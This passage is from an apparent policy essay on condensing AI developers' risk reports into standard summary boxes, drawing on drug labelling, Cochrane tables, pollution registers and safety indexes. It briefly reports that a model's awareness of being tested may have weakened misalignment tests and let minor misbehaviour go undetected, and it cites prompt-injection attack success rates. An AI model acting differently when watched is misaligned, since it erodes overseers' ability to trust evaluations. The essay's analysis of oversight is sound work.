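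METR (2026) broadly agreed with Anthropic's verdict on misalignment in Opus 4.6 but questioned how sensitive the tests were. The model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

A box could name each outside reviewer and state whether they agreed. Patients deciding about aducanumab would have learned a lot from a line reporting the advisory panel's vote against approval. The reviewers should write their own line, because a company might describe a serious objection as a minor one. The line should also state how independent the reviewers are, since a review by another Claude model is useful but is not an outside opinion.

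Severity would also be simple to add. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety standards define risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. A rating of "very low" describes only the probability. A very low chance of a broken website and a very low chance of a million deaths call for different decisions, so a box should state the worst outcome the rating covers.

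The probability of an extreme event is much harder to support, because a record without one is weak evidence that the risk is low. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). So 100 models released without a catastrophe would be compatible with a risk of up to about 3% per model. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 releases without a catastrophe.

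New models also differ from old ones. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi argues that the risk is rising because models' abilities are improving faster than alignment techniques, and that the lack of a disaster so far only modestly offsets this. He is right that the record is weak evidence, but that does not show how high the risk is. A box can only state that the rating is a judgement, not a measured rate.

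A rating can also go out of date while the model stays the same, because the risk depends on the safeguards around the model too. After the incidents, Anthropic paused some of its training and added new monitoring to it. It also widened the checks on how staff use its models, as described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit findings list the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. A box could give the model version, a date and a short list of such conditions, as a milk carton gives a use-by date and storage instructions.

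A box attached to a product would still miss the models a company doesn't release. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report also covers "Model 2", which Anthropic uses only internally and describes as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". A summary for the whole company could include such models, which is a good reason to have one.

Some information has to stay out of any public document. Anthropic removed passages from its risk report on Mythos Preview that could have helped people misuse the model or revealed commercially sensitive details. Anthropic's internal stress-testing team could read the full version, and the company planned to show it to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the cuts were appropriate. A summary box could report their answer in a sentence. Readers would then know whether someone who had seen the full version thought the public one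 was misleading, though not what had been removed.

### How to show uncertainty in a short format

The best evidence suggests that admitting doubt reduces trust only slightly, though companies may worry that the loss would be larger. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement that the figures were uncertain. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and their source fell only slightly, and mostly when the statement was in words instead of a numerical range.

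This supports printing ranges for anything a company has measured, such as a test score or how often a model breaks a rule. It helps less with the overall risk of misalignment, which has no figure to put a range around. Companies would have to express that uncertainty in words, which reduced trust more than ranges did. A small loss of trust may be appropriate, though, since readers should have less confidence in a judgement about catastrophe than in a migration statistic.

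Cochrane reviews of medical research present such judgements in a "summary of findings" table, with a row for each outcome, such as deaths or days in hospital. The columns show the risk with and without the treatment, the number of people studied and how certain the reviewers are of the evidence. Certainty has four grades, from high to very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the grade for reasons fixed in advance, such as flawed studies, conflicting results, too few participants or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They also lower it when the evidence is indirect, for example because a trial measured only a surrogate outcome.

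Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman (2010) tested the format in *Summary-of-findings tables in Cochrane reviews improved understanding and rapid retrieval of key information*. In one trial, 33 people received a review with or without the table. Of those who had the table, 93% answered one question about the results correctly and 87% answered another correctly, compared with 44% and 11% of those who didn't. People with the table also found the key information in about 90 seconds instead of four minutes. The trial was very small, and the public would probably do worse because the participants were already interested in medical evidence. The trial is also weak evidence about the certainty column, because the questions were about the results.

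A certainty column would have made Anthropic's change in August much clearer. The company used one rating for both how large it thought the risk was and how sure it was of that. With separate columns, it could have left the risk at "very low" and lowered the certainty. Readers comparing Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 would have seen that Anthropic had become less sure, though the danger itself may not have changed.

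Strict reviewers would probably give every company the same low grade in this column, because the evidence on catastrophic AI risk is nearly all indirect. That would be honest, but it would not help anyone choose between companies. A hurried reader might also mistake "very low" certainty for more good news. And the rules for lowering the grade require some agreement among experts about what good evidence looks like. Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus, partly because the technology changes so quickly.

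### Grading whole companies

Two public indexes already sum up each AI company in a single grade or score. The AI Safety Index, described earlier, uses letter grades from a panel of experts. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, is closer to a checklist. A company can earn up to 100 points, one for each listed item it discloses, such as where its training data came from.

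An overall letter grade depends on how much weight each area gets. In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would all get a C+ if the grade were based on risk assessment alone. If risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing counted equally, Anthropic would get a B- and the other two would get a C+.

Averaging also hides disagreement among the graders. A company averages a C if all seven experts give it a C, but also if they are deeply divided and three give it an A, one a C and three an F. An index could show the difference in almost no space by printing the highest and lowest grades next to the average.

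Graders who use their own judgment can respond to things that aren't on a list, but companies may struggle to predict what will earn them a better grade. A checklist is more predictable and easier to repeat, but because every item is worth the same number of points, an important disclosure counts no more than a trivial one. The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company can also raise its transparency score by publishing a bad test result. That is sensible for a measure of transparency, but many readers will probably take a high score to mean that a company's models are safe.

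The December 2025 edition of the transparency index shows how far such a reading could mislead. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all in the middle. IBM does not train models as capable as those of the leading developers, so its high score is little guide to catastrophic risk. xAI scores poorly on both indexes, but Meta is in the middle group for transparency and well behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the AI Safety Index.

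The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had added new indicators and new companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that companies became more secretive. The two averages can't be compared directly, just as scores from the old and new versions of Nutri-Score can't.

### Who could act on the summary?

A shopper who thinks a soup has too much salt can buy another, but people exposed to a catastrophic AI risk mostly can't avoid it by choosing a different product. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, the victims would include many people who had never used the model. Boycotting the company or choosing a safer rival would protect them only if enough other customers did the same and the company changed as a result.

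Factory pollution is a closer parallel than food because the neighbours cannot refuse to breathe the air. Since the late 1980s, US law has required many factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and anyone can look up the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell by nearly half in roughly the first decade, although other regulations and changes in how companies estimated their releases probably explain part of the decline. In *Pollution as News* (1995), the economist James Hamilton found that the companies' share prices fell when the first figures came out. Public information can therefore put pressure on a producer even when the people at risk cannot avoid exposure. But the factories reported pounds of chemicals, which outsiders could add up and compare from year to year, and this is much harder to do with a rating of "very low".

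Journalists are probably the most important readers of such a summary. A change of rating is easy to notice and explain, and Axios used the change from "very low" to "low" in its story that Anthropic saw AI risks rising. The Next Web read further into Anthropic's report and found that the company still thought its arguments probably supported the old rating. Both kinds of story are useful, but the second was possible only because the full report was public.

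Honest companies can also suffer from this kind of attention. Anthropic chose the more cautious rating and got a headline about rising risk. A company that kept "very low" on the same evidence would probably have avoided one. If every developer published a box and rated itself, the most candid companies could look the most dangerous, which is a strong argument for independent ratings.

Regulators need a public box less, because they can demand the full report. A common format could still save them time. For instance, staff at California's Office of Emergency Services could spot an unusual answer more easily if all the confidential summaries they receive had the same rows. The main danger is that an agency with few experts might read only the summary.

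Insurers need to know how often a loss will happen and how large it will be, and they cannot set a premium from a phrase such as "very low". *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, which suggests that some insurers would rather not cover them. For insurers that do cover them, the paper proposes four assurance levels, based on how much an auditor could check. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. That scale could fit in a box and would give an insurer more information than the company's rating of itself.

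Voters can influence the laws that developers have to follow, so in principle they have the most at stake and the broadest power of any readers. But few will study a page about AI models before an election. Those who do will need to know whether any company's risk is acceptable and who has the authority to stop it, whereas a customer wants to know which product is better. A table comparing companies could even distract voters from whether the risk is acceptable, because the best of five companies may still be too dangerous.

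Business customers are the readers most like shoppers, since they can choose a supplier and bear many of the everyday risks themselves. One such risk is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack a model that reads it. Anthropic tested several companies' models on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. An attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

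These are absolute rates from one set of attacks, so they suit a box much better than "very low" does. A buyer should still be cautious, because Anthropic ran the test itself. The true gap may be larger, though, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models as they were available to the public, perhaps with safeguards on. The rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not comparable with the others, because the organizers had used that model to find the attacks.

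### False reassurance and unread reports

The strongest worry about a neat box is that it would look more authoritative than it is. Many Americans already overestimate what FDA approval of a drug means, and if the government mandated the box's layout, people could assume it had also checked the contents. The "trust junk" experiment raises a similar concern, because statistics increased support for a discriminatory model.

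But few people read the full reports. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who was most excited about the model's resistance to prompt injection but said this result was "a bit buried in the system card". If someone at the company thinks a favourable result is hard to find, readers will probably have even more trouble finding an unfavourable one.

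People who don't read the report get a summary from a newspaper, a security company or the developer's marketing department, and each chooses what to include. NeuralTrust's readers saw "very low" without the qualification that the risk was higher than for earlier models. The rules for an official box could require that qualification. It is therefore fairer to compare an official summary with the unofficial ones people already use than with 190 pages that most of them will never open.

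By that comparison, a box would be an improvement if it included the doubts along with the rating. A box with only the rating would be worse than the present situation, because it would make a company's own verdict look official without adding any information. Readers might notice the doubts, since a short warning about new drugs changed some people's choices in the drug studies. But those people were thinking about a pill they might take themselves, and a warning about a risk that readers cannot avoid may hold their attention less.
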